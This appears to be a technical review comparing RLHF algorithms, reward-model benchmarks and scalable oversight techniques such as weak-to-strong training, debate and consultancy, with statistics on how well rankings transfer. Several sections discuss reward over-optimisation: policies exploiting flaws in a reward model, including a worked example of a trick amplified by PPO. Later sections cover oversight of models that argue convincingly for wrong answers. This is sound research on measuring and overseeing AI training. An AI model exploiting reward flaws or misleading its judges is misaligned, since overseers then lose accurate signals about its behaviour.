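The largest comparison between tasks is *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 3,500 training runs to compare 17 algorithms on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Each algorithm got the same budget, with three values tried for each of three settings. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful, harmless answers to a user.

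They then compared each trained model with the SFT model on 200 prompts, using a larger, 7-billion-parameter model as judge. REINFORCE is a simple, older form of reinforcement learning, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several answers it has written. Some of the win rates are shown below in percent.

| Algorithm | Summarising | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
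| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| Best-of-N cloning | 68 | 58 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| DQN | 35 | 42 |

The full table has 18 rows because REINFORCE appears with and without a baseline. Across all 18, rho between the two tasks is 0.71, or 0.65 with a 2-billion-parameter judge (both calculated from the table). The correlation is well above the threshold for significance and is the best evidence in this area that rankings carry over between tasks.

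As with the question-answering benchmarks, much of the agreement comes from methods that do poorly on both tasks. Among the nine methods best at summarising, rho falls to 0.44 with the larger judge and 0.16 with the smaller one. With only 200 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so some of this drop must be noise.

IPO falls too far for that, from joint second to thirteenth and from a 69% win rate to 51%, which is no better than the SFT model. Spangher and colleagues nevertheless list IPO among the consistently top-performing algorithms. Their procedure may be part of the explanation, since they selected each algorithm's settings by reward and by overlap with reference texts, and measured win rates only afterwards. They saw some models earn high rewards with repetitive or broken output.

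Transfer looks better when measured by selection loss than by rho. Choosing GRPO because it was best at summarising would lose one point on helpfulness. With the smaller judge, however, IPO and REINFORCE with baseline tie for first at summarising. Choosing IPO would lose 19 points on helpfulness, and choosing REINFORCE with baseline would lose 3.

With the larger judge, DPO beat PPO by at least ten points on both tasks. Earlier studies disagreed about which was better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two from 2024 in which a carefully tuned PPO could match or beat DPO on difficult tasks. Those two are now mainly of historical interest, and the disagreement is partly about what "DPO" means. The original version learns from a fixed set of comparisons, but Spangher and colleagues' version collects new ones during training. Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline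 and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found that such iterative versions beat the original largely because they add an explicit preference model to label the new answers. Methods listed as DPO in different tables may therefore differ in whether they use such a model.

### Testing away from the training data

Someone choosing a method may also need to use the resulting model on kinds of text it wasn't trained on. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another. The win rates below are against human-written summaries, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters trained only on Reddit posts.

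| Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |

DPO's 27-point lead over GRPO disappears on news, and PPO moves from last to first, although the top three there are nearly tied. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO learns whatever distinguishes the preferred answers in a fixed dataset, including quirks of Reddit, while online methods train on their own changing output. They attribute part of PPO's odd result to unstable training that made it forget the Reddit style.

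The best method was different again for safety. After preference training on cybercrime prompts, with no SFT first, OLMo 3 gave safe responses to prompts about violence 76% of the time with KTO and 58% with DPO. KTO scored highest among the methods that had no labels for violence.

Suitable data mattered more than any of these choices. Training DPO on news summaries written by a larger model raised its win rate on news from 58% to 79%. The models' summaries also became monotonous, and about a tenth followed one stock template, which the automatic judge did not penalise.

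### From robots to language

No study appears to adequately test whether preference methods rank the same on control tasks as on language tasks. An adequate study would have to train the same set of methods on both, tune them equally and use enough seeds, but none of the comparisons above includes a control task.

Language training borrowed heavily from control, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists optimal control among the field's origins. Spangher and colleagues' comparison includes several algorithms from that era, so it is the nearest thing to a test of whether control rankings carry over to language. DQN, known for playing Atari games, came last on both language tasks with both judges, 17 to 23 points behind PPO. Yet DQN solved more of Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan's short control tasks than PPO did. This apparent reversal between families is hard to interpret because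 the control experiments used the true reward and the language experiments used a learned one. DQN also has to estimate a value for every possible action, which is much easier with a few buttons than with a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

Methods that skip the reward model also rank differently in control and in language. DPPO was near the bottom on most of Choi and colleagues' control tasks, while DPO is usually near the top on language tasks. DPPO and DPO are different algorithms built on the same idea, so this contrast is weak evidence about whether a ranking would transfer.

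Scoring is another obstacle. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that some domains have a true reward for checking the trained policy, but many uses of human feedback have none. Researchers can measure how far a simulated robot travels, for example, whereas a chatbot's win rate depends on the judge. Mathematics problems with checkable answers are probably the best starting point for a fair comparison, because both families would then have scores that don't depend on a judge.

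## Whether a reward model's test score predicts the behaviour it trains

Anyone who trains a chatbot with PPO on human preferences has to choose a reward model first, and testing every candidate in a full training run is very expensive. Benchmarks are a cheap way to compare candidates instead. Each benchmark contains prompts with one good answer and one or more bad ones, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts on which it scores the good answer highest.

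In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compiled 1,865 such prompts on subjects like mathematics, safety and factual accuracy. Most come with one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. They also scored 17 reward models on five benchmarks: RewardBench 2, its predecessor RewardBench, RM-Bench, and the two halves of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The correlation between any two of the five, calculated from their table, is between 0.89 and 0.98.

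Three of the reward models inflate these figures. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained them on preferences with flipped labels, and the worst of them scores far below the rest on every benchmark. Correlations between ranks instead of scores range from 0.56 to 0.96. That is still fairly good agreement, but it isn't enough to conclude that all of these benchmarks are suitable for choosing a reward model.

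### Picking answers and training on them

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. This doesn't change the language model. Malik and colleagues tried it with 113 reward models and 16 answers per prompt, on seven tests that included mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The average results had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores. They used a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the answers, because stronger models got so many right that the choice between answers mattered less. The correlation would presumably be weaker with a stronger model.

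They then trained the same Tulu model with PPO, once with each of the 17 reward models, and averaged the results over nine tests. Tulu scored 54.1 before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with matching preference data | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
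| Built on Tulu, with other preference data only | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Tulu, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |

For these 17 models, rho between RewardBench 2 and the best-of-16 results is 0.79. Between RewardBench 2 and the PPO results, the squared differences in rank add up to 847, so rho is 1 − (6 × 847)/(17 × 288) = −0.04. The other four benchmarks do little better, with values between −0.07 and 0.18. Even the best-of-16 results have a rho of only 0.14 with the PPO results, although both come from putting the reward model to work. (All of these are calculations from the published table.)

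Without the three spoiled models, rho between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results falls to −0.72, so the higher-scoring reward models tended to produce worse chatbots. The top reward model on RewardBench 2 brought Tulu to 54.5, 6.2 points below the best result and barely above Tulu's starting score.

Malik and colleagues attribute this mostly to the reward models and the policy starting from different model families. The three highest-scoring reward models started from a Llama chatbot, while the policy came from the Tulu series. Two of the three were trained on a mixture of two preference datasets, and their policies scored 54.5 and 55.8. A reward model built on Tulu with the same data and settings produced a policy that scored 60.4, the second-best of all. Preference data had a smaller effect. The two Tulu-based reward models trained only on prompts unlike those in the PPO run did worse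 than the nine with matching data.

Among those nine, the PPO results span just 1.2 points, although RewardBench 2 scores span almost 19. Rho is −0.33, but this is probably noise because the PPO results are so close. As on the offline datasets where the learned reward hardly matters, there was little difference for a benchmark to predict. RewardBench 2 was useful at the bottom of the range, where it identified reward models too poor to use.

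They advise copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than downloading the model itself, since the recipe may transfer even when the trained model doesn't. The Tulu comparison supports this, but it covers only one recipe.

### Tests from 2024

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already tested with real users whether a reward model's test score predicts the behaviour it trains. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbots. It also includes 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, with 32 attempts at each.

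The experiment used nine popular reward models to find out which measurements predict the behaviour a reward model trains. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the answer it scored highest became the preferred answer, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn rank. Training Llama with DPO on these pairs produced nine chatbots that differed only in the reward model used. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine chatbots and a few unaltered models.

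The nine chatbots had ratings between 1,172 and 1,216, each with a margin of error of about ten points. Four of the nine reward models brought no improvement over the original Llama, which had a rating of 1,178, and the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues measured accuracy on the prompt categories where each reward model was weakest, which suggests that training exploits a reward model's weaknesses. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. A reward model's ability to put 20 well-known chatbots in the right overall order had practically no relation to how well it trained a new one.

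With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. It is probably also a little too high, because it was the highest of many measurements. The design also favoured a strong correlation. The test, the training prompts and the final votes all came mostly from Chatbot Arena, so the benchmark closely resembled the target. DPO also trained the chatbot on answers written in advance, so it could not learn from new answers that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO might behave differently. In the later PPO experiment, the human-vote half of their benchmark was the best predictor of the five, but its rho of 0.18 is too weak to be useful.

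The top two reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, came from a team that included several of the same researchers. The voters couldn't know which chatbot they were judging, so the ratings themselves should be fair.

RMB, a benchmark that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, addressed the easier half of the problem. According to Malik and colleagues, RMB's scores were checked against results from best-of-N sampling. A good result on that check is weak evidence about training if best-of-N and training results can diverge, as they did for Tulu.

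### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models are language models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had almost the same accuracy on the HelpSteer3 benchmark (74.1% and 74.7%). When each one supervised the training of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, the rewards rose steadily in both runs. But on outside tests, the chatbot trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B got worse.

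Part of the problem may be that a reward model can prefer the right reply for the wrong reason. For example, it might prefer a sympathetic reply to a cold one only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A chatbot trained with this reward model will learn to write bullet points. Lai and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, compare each explanation with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts rested on reasons that missed the point, against 40% for Qwen3-14B.

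They proposed a stricter score that counts a correct verdict only if the reasons for it are also correct. On HelpSteer3, this score had a correlation of 0.95 with the average results after training, while ordinary accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37. The gap was similar on two other benchmarks.

These correlations appear to be based on seven reward models. Lai and colleagues don't say how many they used, but the six in their main results table plus RRM-32B reproduce both correlations if the chatbot trained with RRM-32B averaged about 54.8. With only seven models, an observed correlation of 0.37 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9.

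RRM-32B also accounts for nearly all of the contrast. Without it, accuracy correlates with the results at 0.81 and the stricter score at 0.90. By rank correlation, accuracy is slightly ahead, with a rho of 0.81 against 0.71 (calculated from the published tables). The comparison also favours the stricter score, because the researchers trained two of the seven reward models to do well on what it measures. RRM-32B did fail, and its accuracy did not predict this, so checking the reasons may be a good way to catch a dangerous reward model. It is still unclear whether checking them ranks ordinary reward models any better than accuracy does.

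### Six reward models and personal taste

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. Each test pairs two answers that are good by general standards, but only one covers the points that matter to the person who asked. The researchers then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO with a very small chatbot (0.5 billion parameters). They had a larger model check the answers against each user's wishes.

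The rank correlation (rho) between the benchmark ranking and the final ranking was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, rho has to reach 0.89 to be significant, so neither value differs reliably from zero. Two older personalised benchmarks had lower correlations for PPO, 0.03 and 0.14, but six models are too few to distinguish these from 0.37.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless call their benchmark a faithful predictor, partly because it scores 0.93 out of 1 for PPO on another measure, NDCG. NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the list, and the most accurate reward model did train the best chatbot. But the benchmark with a rho of only 0.03 still gets an NDCG of 0.66, so a high NDCG is weaker evidence than it looks. They also point out that they measured each reward model's accuracy on hundreds of pairs per subject. That makes the individual accuracies precise, but the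 sample is still only six reward models.

The weak correlation for PPO is largely due to one of the six reward models, InternLM2-1.8B. It was the least accurate, at about 54%, but the chatbot trained with it came second, scoring 0.329 against 0.333 for first place and 0.165 for third. Excluding it raises rho for PPO from 0.37 to 0.90.

Some of the PPO runs also seem to have broken down. Two of the six chatbots scored below the untrained model's average of 0.136, and another scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions but 0.02 on questions about society. A ranking that includes such runs partly measures which ones broke down.

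### Robots

Reward models for robots usually score a video of an attempt by how far the robot got with the task. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained one to give scores from 1 to 5, then tested whether accurate scores lead to better policies. In three simulated tasks with a robot arm, the correlation between the accuracy of the scores and the success of the resulting policy was 0.83.

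Most of the reward models in that comparison were snapshots of one model at different stages of its training, plus the untrained version. The correlation therefore shows that a partly trained reward model is worse for training other models than a finished one. It is much weaker evidence about how to choose between two finished reward models from different laboratories.

They also trained a real arm on two tasks, with 20 test attempts for each result.

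| Source of reward | Average error in marks | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 50% | 80% |
| Person | | 75% | 90% |

The more accurate reward model did much better on both tasks. But with only two reward models to rank, the order would match half the time by chance.

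*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rival reward model trained on comparisons between attempts as well as on progress within each one. The paper tested whether reward models could put failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order. Robometer reached a tau of 0.64, against 0.50 for the 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward and 0.47 for the 8-billion one. On RoboReward's own benchmark, the 8-billion version did better than the 4-billion one, with an average error of 0.67 against 0.85. However, the 0.03 gap in tau may not reflect a real difference between them.

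The reward model with the better ranking again trained better policies. Training a real robot arm with Robometer raised its success on a simple task from 20% to 85%, while RoboReward 4B raised it to 55%. On a two-stage task, success reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. Liang and colleagues observed that RoboReward did worse because it often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. But accuracy wasn't the only difference between the models, since Robometer also gives a reward at every moment of the attempt and a separate signal for success, both of which can help an agent learn.

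Reward accuracy seems to track policy success in robotics, and more closely than in the language experiments with PPO. But there are few comparisons, and in each one the researchers' own reward model won. Most also involve large differences in quality, which any sensible test should detect.

The choice of test still matters. A common one checks whether the reward rises from beginning to end in videos of successful attempts. A reward that simply increased with time would get a perfect score. When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model on robot failures and corrections, it scored 0.73 on this test, but its tau for telling good attempts from bad ones was only 0.10. An agent fails most of the time early in training, so a reward model that can't recognise failure won't help it much.

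### How optimisation finds the errors

A benchmark tests a reward model's judgements on a sample of answers, while training pushes a model towards the answers that score highest. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training will tend to produce more of it. Researchers call it reward over-optimisation when the score keeps rising while the behaviour it was supposed to measure gets worse, as happened with RRM-32B.

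Most PPO training for language models includes a brake, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let r be an answer's reward, p₀ its probability under the starting model and p its probability after training. Training then tries to maximise the average of

r − β × ln(p/p₀)

where β sets the strength of the brake. If training could run to the very end, each answer's probability would be proportional to p₀ × exp(r/β).

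Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a worthless trick, and the reward model gives those answers a reward of 0.35 and all others 0. In a benchmark of paired answers from the same source, about 0.2% of pairs contain the trick, so it can lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. In best-of-16 sampling, at least one of the 16 answers contains it for 1.6% of prompts. But with β at 0.05, as in Malik and colleagues' main PPO runs, full optimisation multiplies the trick's odds by exp(0.35/0.05), or about 1,100, so more than half of the chatbot's answers would contain it.

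Real runs stop well before that point, but the example shows how a reward model can do fine on a benchmark and work well for picking answers, yet still ruin a chatbot trained with it. Ma and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the constraint and may be why some of their runs went so badly.

Over-optimisation can also appear in best-of-N sampling. Frick and colleagues used reward models to select the best answer from increasingly large pools of up to 32. With a perfect reward model, the selected answer would never get worse as the pool grew. On a set of coding problems, however, the answers selected by many reward models improved and then got worse, because a larger pool was also more likely to contain a poor answer that the reward model overrated.

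### Answers the benchmark never showed

A chatbot in training produces its own answers, which may be unlike any in the benchmark. RewardBench 2 takes answers from 20 models, which makes it fair to all reward models, but its answers are not especially close to those of any one chatbot being trained. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from the model they were built on.

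This mismatch can't fully explain the poor PPO results with Llama-based reward models, because the same three reward models were the best of the 17 at choosing among 16 answers that Tulu had also written. They could judge Tulu's answers well at the start, so the problem must have arisen later, perhaps as training moved Tulu towards answers that it had rarely written before and that these reward models misjudged. Nobody has checked this directly. One way would be to save answers from several points in the PPO run, have people label them, and see whether the reward models' accuracy drops as training goes on.

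Test pairs can also be too easy. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues distorted the true reward for HalfCheetah by adding a large bonus for keeping the body at a certain height. The distorted reward still scored a perfect 1.0, the same as the true one, on a test that compares an expert's runs with those of a half-trained agent. The expert was so much better that even the badly distorted reward ranked it first. When they instead used each reward to rank 20 policies of gradually increasing skill, the true reward scored 0.99 and the distorted one 0.52.

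The finer test clearly detects more. But Wang and colleagues designed the rewards to have a known order and checked that their measure recovered it. They didn't train agents on the spoiled rewards to see how much harm the bonus did. They argue that policies are an unreliable measure of a reward, because reinforcement learning can fail even when the reward is good. That is true, and it means some of the missing correlation in all these studies comes from the training and not from the reward models. Still, people who have to train a policy care most about how that policy behaves.

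### Scores too flat to learn from

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which answer it scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gap. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and β is 0.05. If the better answer scores 1 point higher, full optimisation makes the chatbot choose it practically every time. If it scores only 0.01 higher, the odds become exp(0.01/0.05) = 1.22 to 1, and the chatbot chooses it 55% of the time. Dividing all of the reward model's scores by 100 would reduce the gap from 1 to 0.01 without changing the model's accuracy.

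Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Razin and colleagues, which found that how well a reward model works in training depends on both its accuracy and how widely its scores vary across the policy's own answers. If the scores vary little on all answers, rescaling easily fixes the problem. Rescaling doesn't help if the reward model separates the benchmark's answers sharply but gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, because stretching those small differences also stretches the errors in them. In that case, a slightly less accurate reward model with clearer preferences could train a better policy, at least until the policy finds something the reward model clearly prefers by mistake.

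## Choosing an oversight technique for an untested setting

People eventually notice a poor reward model for a chatbot or a robot arm, because they can check the chatbot's answers or watch whether the arm opens a drawer. Researchers develop oversight techniques for cases where people can't check, usually because the model knows more than its supervisors. Anyone choosing a technique for such a case has to rely on experiments on tasks with known answers. Two groups of experiments cover enough kinds of task to show whether the ranking of techniques on one kind holds on others.

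### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model (the student) on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do. Their measure is the share of the gap that the student closes:

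gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

In "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4-family models on labels from weaker models, using 22 language benchmarks, a set of chess puzzles, and the comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models. In reward modelling, the setting closest to real oversight, training on the weak labels alone usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on ground-truth labels. They then tried several additions to this method, and a different one worked best in each setting.

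| Setting | Best technique | How it works | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Confidence loss | Rewards the student for trusting its own predictions, even against the labels | Median gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and strongest student |
| Chess puzzles | Bootstrapping | The small model teaches a slightly larger one, which teaches the next | Accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off |
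| Reward modelling | Generative fine-tuning | The student first learns to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences | Gap recovered rose by about 10 to 20 points |

In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training when the student was not much larger than its supervisor, so its advantage could reverse even on language tasks. A list of winners isn't enough to calculate a rank correlation, but someone who had picked bootstrapping for its chess results would have gained nothing in reward modelling.

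Burns and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the chess result. In chess, students recovered less of the performance gap as they got larger relative to the supervisor, so bootstrapping through several small steps worked better than taking one big step. Larger students did not have this problem on the other tasks. This fits the middle view, since whether bootstrapping helps seems to depend on a measurable feature. But measuring it requires correct labels, which nobody has in the setting where the technique is needed.

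Later work with other models gives the confidence loss some support. The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiments with open models and found that this loss was the only modification with "possible signs of consistently improving generalization". *EnsemW2S* (2025), which tried improving the supervisor instead, reports that combining several weak models made their labels more accurate, but that the students didn't improve when the supervisors were the smallest and the students were much larger. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), a method called RAVEN came first on both image and text classification, so its top rank held across both. But RAVEN is the paper's own method, and papers' comparisons tend to favor the methods they introduce.

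The most direct test of transfer is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter student from a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning four older methods to predict which chatbot answer people prefer. Their best result recovered 23% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. The agents recovered 97% in five days.

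Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, checking solutions in mathematics and in coding. They retuned the settings but didn't change the methods. One idea worked on both tasks, although the news site The Decoder reports its recovery as 94% in mathematics and 47% in coding. The other worked in mathematics but failed in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

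Another top method recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task, but in a more realistic test, on Anthropic's production system with Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the score by only half a point, which is within the noise. The method corrects weak labels using the strong model's own preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too slight to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model would have helped. They may be right, but anyone who had chosen the method for its benchmark score would still have seen little improvement.

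### Debate, consultancy and direct answers

Other techniques try to help the supervisor judge better. In debate, two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks one. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. In direct answering, the judge answers without help.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared the three techniques on nine tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. In three tasks, only the arguing models could read the article that contained the answer. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the arguing models.

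| Comparison | Hidden article (3 tasks) | Text, nothing hidden (5 tasks) | Images (1 task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate and consultancy | Debate better | Debate better | Debate better |
| Debate and direct answering | Debate better for three of four judges | Debate better for one judge, worse for two, no clear difference for one | No clear difference |

Debate beat consultancy on every task, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists two other studies with the same result, including some with human judges. This agreement is weaker evidence about a new setting than it seems, because in all three studies the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believes every consultant is then right only 50% of the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat.

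Kenton and colleagues also looked at the cases in which the strong model argued for the answer it would have chosen. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. In these cases, consultancy gave higher accuracy than debate on the tasks with a hidden article. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with both, and weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy.

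An example with invented numbers shows why the ranking flips. Suppose judges in consultancy reach the right verdict 95% of the time when the strong model is right and 20% when it is wrong, and that in debate the figures are 85% and 50%. If the model is right half the time, consultancy gives 57.5% accuracy and debate 67.5%. If it is right 88% of the time, consultancy gives 86% and debate about 81%. The two are equally accurate when the model is right 75% of the time. So the choice depends on how often the strong model is right, which a supervisor in an untested setting doesn't know.

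The choice also depends on which mistakes matter. When the strong model chose the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often in debate than in consultancy. Someone who wants to avoid rewarding a model for convincing falsehoods might reasonably accept lower overall accuracy in exchange. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) argues that accuracy is the wrong score for this reason, and proposes one based on how much more the judge believes a truthful model than a lying one. If the judge gives the truthful model's answer a probability of 0.8 and the lying model's 0.6, the score is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6 = 0.29. A technique can rank differently under the two scores even on the same task.

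Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the forced roles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model proposes a solution and defends it, and in debate a critic may agree or disagree. The judge then decides whether the solution is correct. They scored judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally and has a maximum of 100. The second column below is the difference between the two models' success rates when each solves the problems alone.

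| Strong model and judge | Strong model's lead when working alone | Gain from debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 8.5 points | 14.0 points |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 8.7 points | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 13.2 points | −0.2 points (not significant) |
| Logic puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 points | 14.0 points |
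| Logic puzzles: Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 31.7 points | 15.7 points |

On the same coding problems, debate worked better for some pairs of models and made no clear difference for others. The size of the strong model's lead doesn't explain this, since it is almost the same in the first two pairs. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They suggest measuring both before relying on debate.

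That test is useful and more specific than anything available for most of the robot methods. But the experiment used five pairs of models, and both conditions failed together in two of them, so it can't show which condition matters or whether a broader difference in ability explains both. Checking whether the critic is better than the judge also requires problems with known answers, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the rule holds for tasks without known answers.

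### What a correlation is worth

The experiments so far make transfer between oversight tasks look patchy. To see how much a patchy correlation is worth, suppose that someone ranks ten techniques on a benchmark, picks the top one and uses it in a new setting. Put each technique's benchmark score and its performance in the new setting on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and assume that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. A technique that scores x on the benchmark then performs at r × x in the new setting on average. The best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so

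expected gain over the average technique = r × 1.54

Selection loss is the shortfall from the best technique in the new setting, which is also 1.54 above the mean on average, so

expected selection loss = (1 − r) × 1.54

Under the same assumptions, the share of pairs that keep their order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians.

| r | Gain over the average technique | Selection loss | Pairs in the same order |
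|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.08 | 60% |
| 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 50% |
| −0.3 | −0.46 | 2.00 | 40% |

Choosing a method with a benchmark whose rankings correlate at 0.3 with those in the new setting brings almost a third of the gain that a perfect benchmark would, even though it gets only 60% of pairs right, a little better than chance. The rank correlations between benchmark families in Yuan and colleagues' table run from 0.19 to 0.90, which would correspond to anything from a small gain to nearly the full gain from a perfect benchmark.

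These gains are in standard deviations, so their practical size depends on how much the techniques differ. If the techniques' success rates in the new setting have a standard deviation of 5 points, the expected loss at r = 0.3 is 5.4 points. If the standard deviation is half a point, the loss is about half a point, and the choice hardly matters. Rho and tau count a reversal of two techniques that differ by 0.2 points in the new setting as fully as a reversal of two that differ by 20, so a low rank correlation can go with a small selection loss.

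Swapping one technique for another matters little only when the two perform almost equally in the new setting. Techniques with similar benchmark scores may still perform very differently elsewhere, as IPO and REINFORCE did in one of Spangher and colleagues' comparisons.

The r in the formula should be the correlation between the benchmark's noisy scores and true performance in the new setting, because the user chooses a method from the noisy scores but gets its true performance. The correlation between two noisy benchmarks somewhat underestimates this r. In the earlier example, with an observed correlation of 0.4 and reliabilities of 0.5, the right value is 0.4/√0.5 = 0.57. Correcting for noise in both benchmarks gives 0.8, which is too high unless somebody also reruns the first benchmark with many more seeds.

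The normality assumption is probably the weakest part. Real methods sometimes collapse, as MBPO did, and a normal distribution makes such failures far too rare. The ten techniques also aren't independent when several are variants of one idea. The figures are a rough guide to how fast a ranking loses its value, but they are of little use for estimating the chance of a disaster.

### Picking the winner, a shortlist, or a consistent order

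Taking the benchmark's top technique requires no testing in the new setting, but if some testing is possible, it is usually better to carry forward a few. If the top three of ten are carried forward and testing reliably shows which works best in the new setting, the expected gain under the assumptions above is approximately 1.1 standard deviations at r = 0.3, compared with 0.46 for taking the top technique alone. At r = 0.9, the gain is about 1.5, compared with 1.39. A shortlist therefore helps most when the benchmark predicts the new setting poorly, as is usual with oversight.

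The test in the new setting doesn't have to be very good. If its scores correlate at only 0.5 with what people care about, picking the best of the three still gains about 0.7 at r = 0.3. For example, experts could spend days settling a few dozen hard questions, then see which technique leads non-experts to the same answers. This helps only if the experts are right and their questions resemble the rest.

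A more cautious rule is to trust that one method ranks above another only if it did so in every benchmark family. Yuan and colleagues' experiments cover twelve combinations of backbone, reward model and labels, which form 66 pairs. Of these, 36 keep the same order in locomotion, navigation and manipulation (calculated from the ranks given earlier), compared with the 16 or 17 or so expected if the three rankings were unrelated. Dropping every combination that some other combination beats in all three families leaves three candidates.

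The rule usefully discards nine combinations and keeps the best ones in each family. But one of the three it keeps is the TD3BC combination that narrowly won locomotion and failed almost completely in manipulation. Rank order alone gives that narrow win as much weight as the failure. If we instead choose the combination that was never far behind the best, we get the IQL runner-up in locomotion.

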